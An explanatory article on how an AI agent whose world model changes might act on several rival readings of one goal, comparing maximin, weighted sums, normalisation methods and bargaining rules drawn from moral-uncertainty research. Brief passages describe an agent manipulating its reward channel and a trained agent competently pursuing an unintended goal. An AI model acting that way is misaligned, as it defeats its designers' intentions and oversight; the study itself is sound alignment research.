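# Bargaining between rival readings of one goal: normalisation, Nash bargaining and the moral parliament

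## How one goal comes to have several readings

An artificial agent needs a description of the world to pursue a goal, because the description settles which things the goal can be about. If the agent replaces that description with a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything definite, or it may fit several things that the old description did not distinguish. AI safety researchers call this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the set of things that a description of the world contains. One response is to look for the single correct translation of the old goal. Another, when several translations fit equally well, is to try to act on all of them at once by treating them as parties that bargain, vote or divide the agent's resources. Philosophers worked out rules of this kind for people who are unsure which moral theory is true.

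### World models and utility

A world model is an agent's description of what exists and how it changes. In its simplest mathematical form, it lists the possible states and, for each state and each action the agent can take, the probabilities of the states that may follow. Some systems keep this model as a separate part that a programmer can inspect. The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026) was built for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments whose rules the player must discover. It writes its guesses about the mechanics as Python code and plans by running that code to simulate what would happen next.

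In other systems, the model may exist even though nobody can point to it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the policy of a sufficiently general agent (the rule by which it picks its actions) determines a model of its environment, up to a bounded error. The proof gives the agent composite goals, each of which it can satisfy in two ways. It can take action *a* first and then bring about a certain transition at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or take action *b* first and then bring about the transition more than *k* times. A competent agent's first action shows which way is more likely to succeed, so an observer can work out the probability of the transition by varying *k*.

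A utility function turns a goal into numbers. It gives each outcome a score, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected score, meaning the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The scores carry less information than they seem to. Suppose an agent scores three outcomes 0, 8 and 10. These numbers fix a preference between gambles: the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and an 80% chance of the best outcome with a 20% chance of the worst, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Scores of 50, 66 and 70 fix exactly the same preference. In general, if $u$ describes an agent, so does

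$$u' = a\,u + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

because $E[a\,u+b] = a\,E[u]+b$ puts all gambles in the same order. Utility therefore has no natural zero and no natural unit, much as nothing in nature chooses between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, build the same freedom into their treatment of moral theories: they assume no privileged zero for any theory and no privileged way of comparing one theory's units with another's. For a single utility function this is harmless. The trouble starts when somebody wants to add two of them together.

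### What a new model does to an old goal

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility function is a function of how atoms move. If the agent is given a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The utility function then has no input, even though the agent has not learned that its goal was mistaken, and the agent cannot plan until somebody repairs the function.

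Redefining the terms one level down only postpones the problem. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent meant to make diamond. A programmer can define a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and a proton as a thing made of quarks, but the definition may fail again if quarks are made of unknown particles. Stating the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs would avoid this, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does so by maximising the values arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what happens in the environment, and the reward signal is a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

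His own proposal is to build a map between the two models. Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The map $\phi$ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the agent then scores a new state by the average old utility of the states it maps to:

$$U'(s) = \sum_{t \in O_0} \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t).$$

The old utility function needs no editing, and the whole difficulty moves into the choice of $\phi$. De Blanc asks that $\phi$ depend only on the structure of the two models and never on how anyone labelled their states, and that it come close to a perfect one-to-one match whenever the models nearly match. To measure closeness he adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, running from old states to new ones. (It need not be a true inverse.) A good pair of maps lets either model simulate the other. Start from a new state, carry it into the old model,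 use the old model to predict the effect of an action, carry the prediction back, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly. Then do the same in the other direction, and compare the sensory predictions too. In symbols, he looks for the pair that minimises

$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}),$$

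where $T^x$ is a model's table of transitions under action $x$, $A$ is its table of sensory outputs, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

He tried this on a small example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. He ran a hill-climbing program ten times, each time starting from random maps and making small improvements. In the best result, each end of the new corridor maps to the matching end of the old one, the second square maps to the second, and the fourth maps to the third. The middle square is split between the old second square, with probability 0.503, and the old third, with probability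 0.496. The translated goal gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as one would hope.

That result depended heavily on the choice of goal. Had the agent's goal been to stand on the second square, the same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square 0.503. The 0.503 comes from the way the map splits the middle square, and it is hard to defend as an account of what the goal meant. "The second of four squares" might have meant one step from the left end or a third of the way along, which were the same place in the old corridor but are different places in the new one.

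De Blanc's program found several local optima, maps that no small change improves, and he reported the best of them. He does not show that two different maps ever tie for first place, but ties are easy to construct. Suppose the old model contains two states that behave alike in every respect the agent can detect, and the new model contains two counterparts. There are two ways to pair the old states with the new ones, and because the criterion ignores labels, both maps get the same score. If the programmer gave the two old states different utilities, because he cared about something the sensors do not register, then the maps yield different goals but score equally well. Exact symmetry of this sort may be rare. Looser ties are probably common, since the criterion is one choice among several (de Blanc calls his method ad hoc), and another reasonable measure of fit could rank the maps differently.

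A goal can also gain several readings if the old model treated two quantities as one because they had always moved together. This matters more for what follows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the problem. It defines two utility functions as "goal-environment ambiguous" on a set of situations if they make exactly the same policies optimal in each of those situations. Outside the set, there may still be a situation in which every policy that is optimal for the second function is very bad by the first. A lemma in the paper shows that if training guarantees only that an agent does well by the intended function inside the set, it may produce an agent that competently pursues the other function everywhere. The cases that an old world model described correctly play much the same part as a training set. The rival translations agree about what to do in those cases,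 so no record of past success can tell them apart.

These cases need separate treatment. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods, and that one broad group of them comes from changes in granularity. The corridor belongs to that group, since the agent ends up with a finer picture of the same thing. But if an agent finds two quantities where it had seen one, looking more closely will not tell it which of the two it was supposed to care about.

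### Concepts that are guaranteed to carry over

Many concepts survive a change of theory intact, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this is guaranteed. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must account for everything that connects the two parts, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are statistically independent once the latent is known. This condition is called mediation. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

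Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's exactly when it also meets a condition called redundancy, which means that it can be computed from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. Any mediator must contain the information that both parts share. A redundant variable consists of such information, so every mediator determines it, including Bob's. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either part alone. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the detailed states of distant chunks give no information about each other.

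The result tolerates some error. In one worked example, a person flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes the median, and then flips it another thousand times. The second batch predicts the first batch's median almost perfectly, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

This theorem has two limits for an agent in an ontological crisis. First, it assumes that both models make the same predictions, but an agent usually drops a model because it predicted badly, so the guarantee covers only the part of the world that the old model got right. Second, natural latents do not always exist. For example, let $X_1$ be everything above ground in a wood and $X_2$ everything below. In an oak wood, counting trunks and counting root systems give the same figure, so "the number of trees"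 can be read off from either part. In an aspen grove there may be no single number that fits both parts, because aspen trunks can share one root system, and a count might give forty above ground and one below.

### The tree example

Suppose an agent's goal is "more trees". In its old world model, every trunk had its own root system and its own patch of living soil, so the three came in equal numbers and one word covered them all. The new model includes aspens, whose trunks can share a root system, and it allows for planting to damage soil life. The goal now has three readings. A reading is a candidate translation of the old goal into the new model, given as a utility function over outcomes. Trunk counts trunks, Root counts root systems, and Soil counts undisturbed soil life. Each reading has a weight, its share of credence, and the weights sum to 1. Soil gets only 0.1 because it is a strained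 way to understand "more trees".

The agent can leave the land alone. It can clone an existing grove by raising new shoots from its roots, which churns up the ground. It can sow seed, which produces fewer trunks but gives each tree its own roots. Or it can mix the methods, using each where the land suits it.

| Option | Trunk (weight 0.5) | Root (weight 0.4) | Soil (weight 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
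| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone | 10 | 2 | −10 |
| Seed | 4 | 10 | −2 |
| Mixed | 8 | 7 | −4 |

None of the four options is dominated, meaning that no option does at least as well as another on all three readings and better on at least one. Choosing among them requires a rule, and there are four simple ones to consider before bargaining.

One rule is to follow the weightiest reading. Trunk has the largest weight and Clone has the highest Trunk score, so the agent clones. The equivalent rule for moral theories is called "my favourite theory", and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report two objections to it. The first is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. If Trunk is split into "trunks of any height" and "trunks taller than a person", with a weight of 0.25 each, Root becomes the weightiest reading at 0.4 and the agent sows seed instead, although only the way of counting has changed.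 The second is that the rule ignores how much is at stake, because it considers only Trunk scores. Moving from Clone to Mixed would lower the Trunk score by a fifth of the best attainable score, but raise the Root score from 2 to 7 out of a possible 10.

**Maximin** selects the option whose worst score across the readings is highest. The worst scores are 0 for Leave alone, −10 for Clone, −2 for Seed and −4 for Mixed, so the agent leaves the land alone. This is paralysis, because every action scores worse than inaction on some reading. Maximin ignores the weights, so the Soil reading would have the same effect with a weight of 0.001. Adding a reading can lower an option's worst score but never raise it, so an agent that considers more readings becomes less likely to act.

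Maximin also depends on where each reading's zero is set, although utility has no natural zero. Adding 20 to every Soil score leaves Soil's preferences unchanged, but the worst scores become 0 for Leave alone, 2 for Clone, 4 for Seed and 7 for Mixed, so maximin picks Mixed. The paralysis therefore depends on setting every reading's zero at leaving the land alone, a natural convention that still needs defending. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) designed "soft maximin" functions for AI systems with conflicting objectives, which penalise losses heavily without letting the worst score decide everything. One of these functions learned faster than the previous best method in an established test environment. They still need a zero below which a score counts as a loss.

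**The random dictator.** Here the agent draws a reading at random, with probability equal to its weight, and takes that reading's top-scoring option. It clones with probability 0.5, sows seed with probability 0.4 and does nothing with probability 0.1. The expected scores are

- Trunk: 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.6
- Root: 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 5
- Soil: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−2) + 0.1 × 0 = −5.8

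The lottery doesn't require comparing units across readings or setting a zero point, and splitting Trunk into two near-copies doesn't change the odds as long as both copies still rank Clone first. It does require each reading to have a single best option, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, and each does in the tree example. But the lottery is wasteful, because Mixed yields 8, 7 and −4, which is better than the lottery on every reading, including Soil.

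**The raw weighted sum.** Multiply each score by the weight of its reading and add up. Philosophers who apply this rule to moral theories call it maximising expected choiceworthiness. Mixed comes out ahead with 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × (−4) = 6.4, against 5.8 for Seed, 4.8 for Clone and 0 for Leave alone. That looks like the sensible compromise, and it uses all the information in the table. It also assumes that one point of Trunk, one point of Root and one point of Soil are worth the same, which nothing in the example supports. Replace each utility function $u_i$ by $a_i u_i + b_i$, as anyone is free to do, and the sum becomes

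$$\sum_i w_i (a_i u_i + b_i) = \sum_i (w_i a_i)\, u_i + \text{constant}.$$

The zeros $b_i$ drop out, so the weighted sum escapes the problem that maximin had. The units $a_i$ stay, and they multiply the weights. Whoever chooses the units is choosing the weights a second time, and with a free hand can obtain any of the four answers:

| Units | Leave alone | Clone | Seed | Mixed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
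| As in the example | 0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 | Mixed |
| Trunk scores × 3 | 0 | 14.8 | 9.8 | 14.4 | Clone |
| Soil scores × 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | Seed |
| Soil scores × 40 | 0 | −34.2 | −2.0 | −9.2 | Leave alone |

Moral philosophy has an extreme case of the same effect. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* starts with a person who mostly believes that the average welfare of a population matters but gives a little credence to the view that the total matters. If the choice is between creating one person and creating a thousand, a naive weighted sum follows the total view because its numbers are bigger. If the person also gives a tiny credence to a theory that multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population, that theory alone determines the result. The paper proposes normalising the utility functions, which means rescaling them to a common size before adding them.

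### Rules made for rival moral theories

An agent in this position might hope to learn which reading is right. The LessWrong entry *Moral uncertainty* applies the term to an AI with an uncertain utility function. In its example, eating cake is worth €8 to an agent if Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy and €10 if he did not, so the agent has a reason to study history. The entry adds that this kind of uncertainty must be resolvable by some conceivable observation to function as uncertainty at all. The agent in *OPINE-World*, which also keeps several candidate goals open, meets this condition because it can explore its environment and see what earns reward. The condition is harder to meet for Trunk and Root. Both readings are stated in the same new world model and come with the same predictions about every wood and every root, so studying woods and roots will not show which reading is right. Asking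 whoever set the goal might, but whether that person's intention also supplies the missing common unit is a separate dispute.

An agent still has to act while several readings of its goal remain open, and the more careful rules for doing so come from the study of moral uncertainty. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining model, the players are the moral theories to which a person gives some credence. Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) uses an imaginary parliament to deal with the same kind of doubt. Some other work is closer to the problem of interpreting goals. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) compares uncertainty over ethical theories with uncertainty over an AI system's reward function. The difference it focuses on is that the rewards implied by different theories are not comparable in scale. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler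 propose parliaments of AI delegates for questions of economics, transport and farming as well as ethics.

None of these works covers bargaining between several readings of one goal left over from a change of world model. Applying the rules to the tree example is therefore an argument from analogy. In both cases, a single agent must choose using several weighted utility functions with no agreed unit. The analogy does not require the readings to have wills of their own. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt likewise say that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, and they judge a bargaining rule by whether it gives acceptable advice.

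## Adding up the readings after equalising their range or variance

In the tree example, the raw weighted sum's choice of Mixed depends on the units in the table. If a programmer records soil life in a unit a hundred times smaller, the sums become 0 for Leave alone, −94.2 for Clone, −14 for Seed and −33.2 for Mixed. The agent now leaves the land alone, although Soil's preferences have not changed.

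Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with little credence controls the decision because its numbers are large. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines fanaticism mathematically and proposes two replacements for the sum. One picks the option with the highest trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme scores, and the other picks the option with the highest median. Either would limit the damage from Soil's large numbers, but both may compare one option's Trunk score with another option's Root score, so they need a common zero as well as a common unit. Normalisation keeps the sum, which needs no common zero, and tries to give the readings a common unit.

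### How each method sets the unit

Every method here divides a reading's utility function $u_i$ by a number $N_i$ that measures how far apart its scores lie. The agent then picks the option $o$ that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{u_i(o)}{N_i}.$$

Rewriting $u_i$ in a smaller unit multiplies both $u_i$ and $N_i$ by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. The methods differ only in their choice of $N_i$. In the formulas below, $\mu_i$ is the mean of $u_i$ over the options, and $q(o)$ is the probability assigned to option $o$, which for now is the same for every option.

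- Range: $N_i = \max u_i - \min u_i$. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this for moral theories, and economists know it as the zero-one rule.
- Mean-max: $N_i = \max u_i - \mu_i$. Its mirror image, mean-min, uses $\mu_i - \min u_i$.
- Variance: $N_i = \sqrt{\sum_o q(o)\,(u_i(o)-\mu_i)^2}$, the standard deviation. Dividing by it gives every reading a variance of 1.
- Mean difference: $N_i = \sum_{o,o'} q(o)\,q(o')\,|u_i(o)-u_i(o')|$, the average gap between two options drawn at random.
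- Random dictator: $N_i = u_i(o_i^*) - \sum_j w_j\,u_i(o_j^*)$, where $o_j^*$ is the favourite option of reading $j$. This is the gap between a reading's best score and its expected score under the random-dictator lottery.

A reading that scores all options alike has $N_i = 0$. It doesn't affect the choice, so the agent can drop it from the sum.

*Best utility normalisation method to date?*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, proposes the random-dictator version. Armstrong had favoured mean-max, which measures how far a utility function's best policy improves on a random one, but he found "random policy" hard to define. If a machine can output A, B′ or anything else, typing at random produces A about twice as often as B′, which nobody thinks should affect the comparison of values. A random policy also includes actions that every utility function ranks low, whereas the random-dictator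 lottery includes only policies that at least one utility function ranks highest.

Readings that already share a unit should be normalised together. "Trunks of any height" and "trunks taller than a person" both count trunks, and normalising them separately would lose the one comparison the agent can make with confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, following the philosopher William MacAskill, merges comparable theories into a single "virtual" theory before dealing with the rest.

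The tree example gives these results. The range row sets each reading's worst option to 0, and the other rows set Leave alone to 0. The choice of zero shifts every score in a row equally, so it cannot change which option wins.

| Method | Trunk's unit | Root's unit | Soil's unit | Leave alone | Clone | Seed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
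| Mean-max | 4.5 | 5.25 | 4 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Variance | 3.84 | 3.96 | 3.74 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.48 | 1.64 |
| Mean difference | 4.25 | 4.38 | 4 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.48 |
| Random dictator | 3.4 | 5 | 5.8 | 0 | 1.46 | 1.35 | 1.67 |

All five methods choose Mixed. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the three readings spread their scores similarly, each over a range of ten points. Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, considers two utility functions that take exactly the same values but assign them to different options. He argues that the agent can then regard itself as having one utility function and being unsure which option leads to which outcome. The ordinary weighted sum handles this kind of factual uncertainty. Any method that normalises each function on its own gives the same answer here. The first four methods do this,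 but the random-dictator method does not, since each reading's unit depends on the favourites of the others.

### An option that every reading ranks low

Now add a fifth option, Fell, in which the agent cuts the wood down with heavy machines. Trunk scores it −90. Root scores it 0, because the stumps stay alive, and Soil scores it −10. Fell is dominated by each of the other four options, so no sensible rule would choose it, and one might expect the agent to go on choosing Mixed. Both main methods change their answer to Seed:

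| Method | Leave alone | Clone | Seed | Mixed | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −1.42 |
| Random dictator | 0 | 1.46 | 1.35 | 1.67 | −13.41 |

Fell increases Trunk's range from 10 to 100 and its standard deviation from 3.84 to 38.4. Dividing Trunk's scores by either number therefore shrinks the gaps between Clone, Seed and Mixed, the options the agent might take, to a tenth of their former size. Trunk still has half the weight, but it has almost no effect on the choice between these options, so Root's scores determine the choice. Mean-max and mean difference normalisation also switch to Seed.

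One remedy is to delete dominated options before computing the units, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison* mentions as a possible additional requirement. This solves the problem with Fell. The random-dictator method solves it without deletion, since Fell is no reading's favourite. But both remedies fail if the example changes slightly. Suppose the agent fells the wood by hand, without machines, and the extra light slightly improves soil life, so that the scores are −90, 0 and 1. Soil now ranks this option first, so it is no longer dominated, and the lottery fells the wood with probability 0.1. Trunk's unit under the random-dictator method rises from 3.4 to 12.4, and Seed beats Mixed by 0.93 to 0.82. Range normalisation also picks Seed, by 0.40 to 0.28 with Leave alone at zero.

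No method of this kind can fully avoid the problem if it also treats the readings and options even-handedly. Take two readings of equal weight and two options, A with scores 2 and 0, and B with scores 0 and 1. Doubling the second reading's scores, which changes none of its preferences, makes the two options mirror images, so an even-handed method must declare a tie. Then add C, with scores 0 and 2, and D, with scores 1 and 0. The four options are already symmetric between the readings, so the method must leave the units as they are, and the tie is broken, with A beating B by 2 to 1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives up full independence of irrelevant options to keep symmetry. A commenter on the post preferred the opposite choice because he worried that somebody could rig the result in favour of one theory by adding impossible outcomes that a rival theory scores as extremely good or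 extremely bad. Fell works in this way, and reporting false scores for a reading could rig the result similarly.

### The equal-say argument for variance

If irrelevant options can affect the result of every method, we need other grounds for choosing between them. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a "principle of equal say", on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They show why this matters using average and total utilitarianism, the two views from the earlier example. Suppose the two agree about the value of worlds with one person in them. In a world of billions, total utilitarianism then has far more at stake and settles almost every decision. If they agree instead about worlds with $10^{100}$ people, average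 utilitarianism settles almost every decision, even for somebody who thinks it unlikely to be true.

Their argument against range normalisation uses the example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. The absolutist theory puts nearly all options into two groups, permitted and forbidden, so the gap between lying and telling the truth is its whole range. Range normalisation therefore treats the lie as being as bad for absolutism as ten billion lives of agony are for utilitarianism, and it requires Sophie to tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Variance normalisation gives the absolutist theory a narrower range, because a theory that puts many options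 at its extremes has a large standard deviation relative to its range.

The mean-max method fails a test of symmetry. If one theory rates most options as nearly as good as possible and a few as terrible, and a second theory is its exact inverse, mean-max gives the first far more influence, because its best score lies close to its mean. Mean-min favours the second. Variance, mean difference and range treat the two alike.

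Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord then try to derive a method from a definition of equal say. Their first derivation rests on three assumptions. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a weighted sum. A theory's influence is its distance from the nearest such flat theory. And the distance in question is the ordinary, Euclidean one. With $n$ options, a theory is a point in $n$-dimensional space whose coordinates are its scores, and the flat theories form the diagonal line on which all coordinates are equal. The nearest point on that line to $(u_1,\dots,u_n)$ is $(\mu,\dots,\mu)$, so the distance is

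$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(u_k-\mu)^2},$$

which is the standard deviation multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$. For the four original options the distances are 7.68 for Trunk, 7.92 for Root and 7.48 for Soil. Equal say then means rescaling the three readings until the distances match, and this is variance normalisation.

The conclusion depends most on the third assumption, about how to measure distance. If distance is the sum of the differences along each coordinate, the same argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. If distance is the largest single difference, the argument supports equalising the range. The argument for the Euclidean measure is that it treats all directions in the space alike, but the three philosophers admit that it is not obviously the right one. Their first derivation therefore supports a narrower conclusion, which is that we can rule out mean-max and mean-min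 because they correspond to no natural distance.

The second derivation borrows the idea of voting power, the probability that a vote decides an election when nothing is known about the other votes. In place of a vote, add a tiny amount of credence $p$ to a theory $T$ and ask how often this changes the decision. Let $S$ be the sum of everything else, and suppose that $S$ puts option B slightly ahead of option A while $T$ prefers A. The extra credence reverses the order only if B's lead is smaller than about $p\,(T(A)-T(B))$. For small $p$ the probability of this is

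$$p\,(T(A)-T(B))\,f,$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the gap between A and B at zero, the point at which they tie. Averaged over pairs of options, a theory's chance of being decisive is proportional to its mean difference. So equalising the chance of being decisive yields the mean-difference method.

But a theory may win often on small matters and lose on large ones. The philosophers therefore multiply the chance of changing the decision by the amount gained, measured on the theory's own normalised scale. The gain is also $T(A)-T(B)$, so the product contains $(T(A)-T(B))^2$. The average squared difference between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so equalising the expected gain means equalising the variance. They find this second version more natural because voting power ought to reflect how much a win is worth.

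The proof needs five assumptions about the range of situations that the decision-maker might face:

1. The gap between any two options varies smoothly, so that exact ties have no special probability.
2. Near-ties can happen.
3. The chance of changing a decision, per unit of added credence, does not grow without limit across decisions.
4. Before anything is known about the theories, no option is more likely than another to come out ahead.
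5. Whether one option is available does not depend on which others are.

The first three are technical. The fourth describes somebody who does not yet know which theories are in play, but an agent with the tree table knows them, and knows that Clone is Trunk's best option and Soil's worst. The fifth is also doubtful for the tree example, since an agent with the tools to fell a wood by machine can usually fell it by hand. Equalising variance is therefore fair in the way that a voting system can be fair when people choose it before they know the parties. That doesn't mean it gives Trunk, Root and Soil equal influence over the decision in the table.

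Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord themselves raise a more basic objection, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, an accurate calculation should reflect that. They reply that normalisation may have any of three aims: to state how theories really compare, to stop high-stakes theories from taking over, or to put incomparable theories on one scale so that a person can act. Equal say is clearly relevant to the second and third aims, but the three philosophers disagree about the first. The third aim suits readings of one goal as long as nothing in the goal's history fixes a common unit. If outcomes that the old model described without ambiguity do fix one, equal say is not needed, but whether they do is a separate question.

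### Duplicated options and irrelevant observations

Armstrong worked on the problem with the same three philosophers and weighed the methods differently. The conditions that he lays down in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* concern the description of the choice. A method should give a utility function and its exact reverse the same unit. Listing an option twice should change nothing if every utility function scores the copies alike. And it should make no difference whether the agent can observe some fact that no utility function cares about. The methods meet these conditions as follows:

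| Method | Same unit for a reading and its reverse | Unaffected by duplicated options | Unaffected by irrelevant observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean-max | no | no | yes |
| Variance | yes | no | no |
| Mean difference | yes | no | no |
| Random dictator | no | yes | yes |

Duplicate options can change the decision in the tree example under variance normalisation. Suppose the agent may file its decision under any of five reference numbers, and the programmer lists all five versions of Leave alone and Clone but only one each of Seed and Mixed, making twelve entries. Leave alone and Clone are at opposite ends of Trunk's scale but close together on Root's, so the extra copies raise Trunk's standard deviation to 4.65 and lower Root's to 3.00. Variance normalisation therefore gives Trunk's scores less weight and Root's more, and Seed now beats Mixed by 1.72 to 1.71.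 Under range normalisation, Mixed still wins by the same margin, because extra copies don't change a reading's maximum or minimum.

A defender of variance can answer that the options should carry probabilities, so that five copies share the probability of one. This works, but the agent then needs to know which options are copies and how likely each distinct option is. The third condition is harder to answer. Suppose the agent has equal chances of a job at a northern site, where only Trunk's scores differ between options, and a job at a southern site, where only Root's do. Its plans say what to do at each. Now suppose that at the southern site it will also notice whether the bird overhead is a crow or a magpie, which are equally likely and make no difference to any reading's scores. Its plans can now prescribe different actions for crows and magpies. Most such plans mix good and bad actions,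 so their Root scores bunch around the mean and Root's variance over plans falls by half. Variance normalisation then increases Root's influence by 41%.

The range stays the same, because the best plan takes the best action whichever bird appears, and the worst plan takes the worst. In practice, agents notice too many irrelevant things for anyone to list and remove them all before computing a variance.

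Work in economics also supports normalising by range. John Harsanyi showed that if a group ranks gambles by expected utility and respects its members' shared preferences, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, but his theorem does not determine the weights. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives axioms that only one rule satisfies, which is to average the members' beliefs and add their utilities after giving them the same range. (Readings of one goal share a world model, so they have no differing beliefs to average.) *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists several earlier derivations of the range-normalised sum, which economists call relative utilitarianism, and offers a simpler proof from axioms that are easier to interpret. The axioms compare the group's rankings across different sets of individual preferences, and the rule resembles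 range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate between 0 and 1. Both features carry over to an agent's readings.

None of this addresses Sophie's problem. Range behaves better formally, while variance is less easily dominated by a theory that sorts everything into two groups. Armstrong uses range as his working method in *Synthesising divergent preferences*, but comments that neither it nor any other method has especially nice properties.

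His own random-dictator version meets two of the three conditions and is good at finding compromises. Suppose each of $n$ utility functions gives 1 to its own favourite, ½ to an option they all rank second, and 0 to everything else. The random-dictator lottery never picks the shared second choice. The sum normalised by that lottery gives the second choice $n/2$ and each favourite 1, so it picks the second choice whenever $n$ is greater than 2.

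The drawback, which Armstrong calls "the rich get richer", is that a utility function's weight counts twice. Suppose two utility functions have opposite favourites, scores between 0 and 1, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The lottery gives the first function 0.9 on average, so its unit is only 0.1. The second gets 0.1 and has a unit of 0.9. Dividing the weights by these units gives 9 and 0.11, a ratio of 81 to 1 instead of the original 9 to 1. In the tree example, one point of Trunk counts 8.5 times as much as one point of Soil, up from 5 times in the raw sum, and Clone moves ahead of Seed. Nine utility functions that roughly agree get a similar double advantage over a tenth that disagrees. Replacing the weights with their square roots restores 9 to 1 in the simple case, but Armstrong notes that this kind of repair produces jumps when a weight approaches zero or when two utility functions become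 identical. He was not sure how serious the problem is.

### Normalising one decision or all of them

So far the agent has computed its units from the options in front of it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this the narrow approach, a term they take from the economist Amartya Sen. The broad approach sets the units once, across all the decisions the agent might face. In their preferred version, the unit is the average range or variance of the possible option sets, weighted by the agent's prior probability of facing each set.

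They prove that every narrow method gives cyclic choices in some cases. Their example has three theories and three options:

| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a statistical method gives every theory the same gap between them after normalisation, so the option favoured by theories with more total credence wins. Theories R and T prefer B to A, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Theories R and S prefer C to B, so C wins by the same margin. Theories S and T prefer A to C, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The agent's choices between pairs therefore form a cycle.

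Narrow methods also remove differences in stakes. Suppose the agent must choose between Seed, which scores 4 on Trunk and 10 on Root, and a careless version, which scores 4.01 on Trunk and 2 on Root. Soil scores them the same. A narrow method rescales Trunk's difference of 0.01 to the same size as Root's difference of 8, so the agent chooses the careless version because Trunk's weight of 0.5 is greater than Root's 0.4. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider this the more important reason for preferring the broad approach, since a decision about whether to lie may matter greatly to a Kantian and little to a utilitarian.

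Broad units cannot produce cycles, because the agent adds up the same rescaled functions every time. They also weaken the effect of Fell but don't remove it. The effect now depends on how likely the agent was to face a choice that includes Fell. If all the agent's decisions offer the four original options and a fraction of them also offer Fell, range normalisation switches from Mixed to Seed once that fraction exceeds about 5%, even in decisions that don't offer Fell. Variance normalisation switches at a little over 1%, because it squares the distance to −90.

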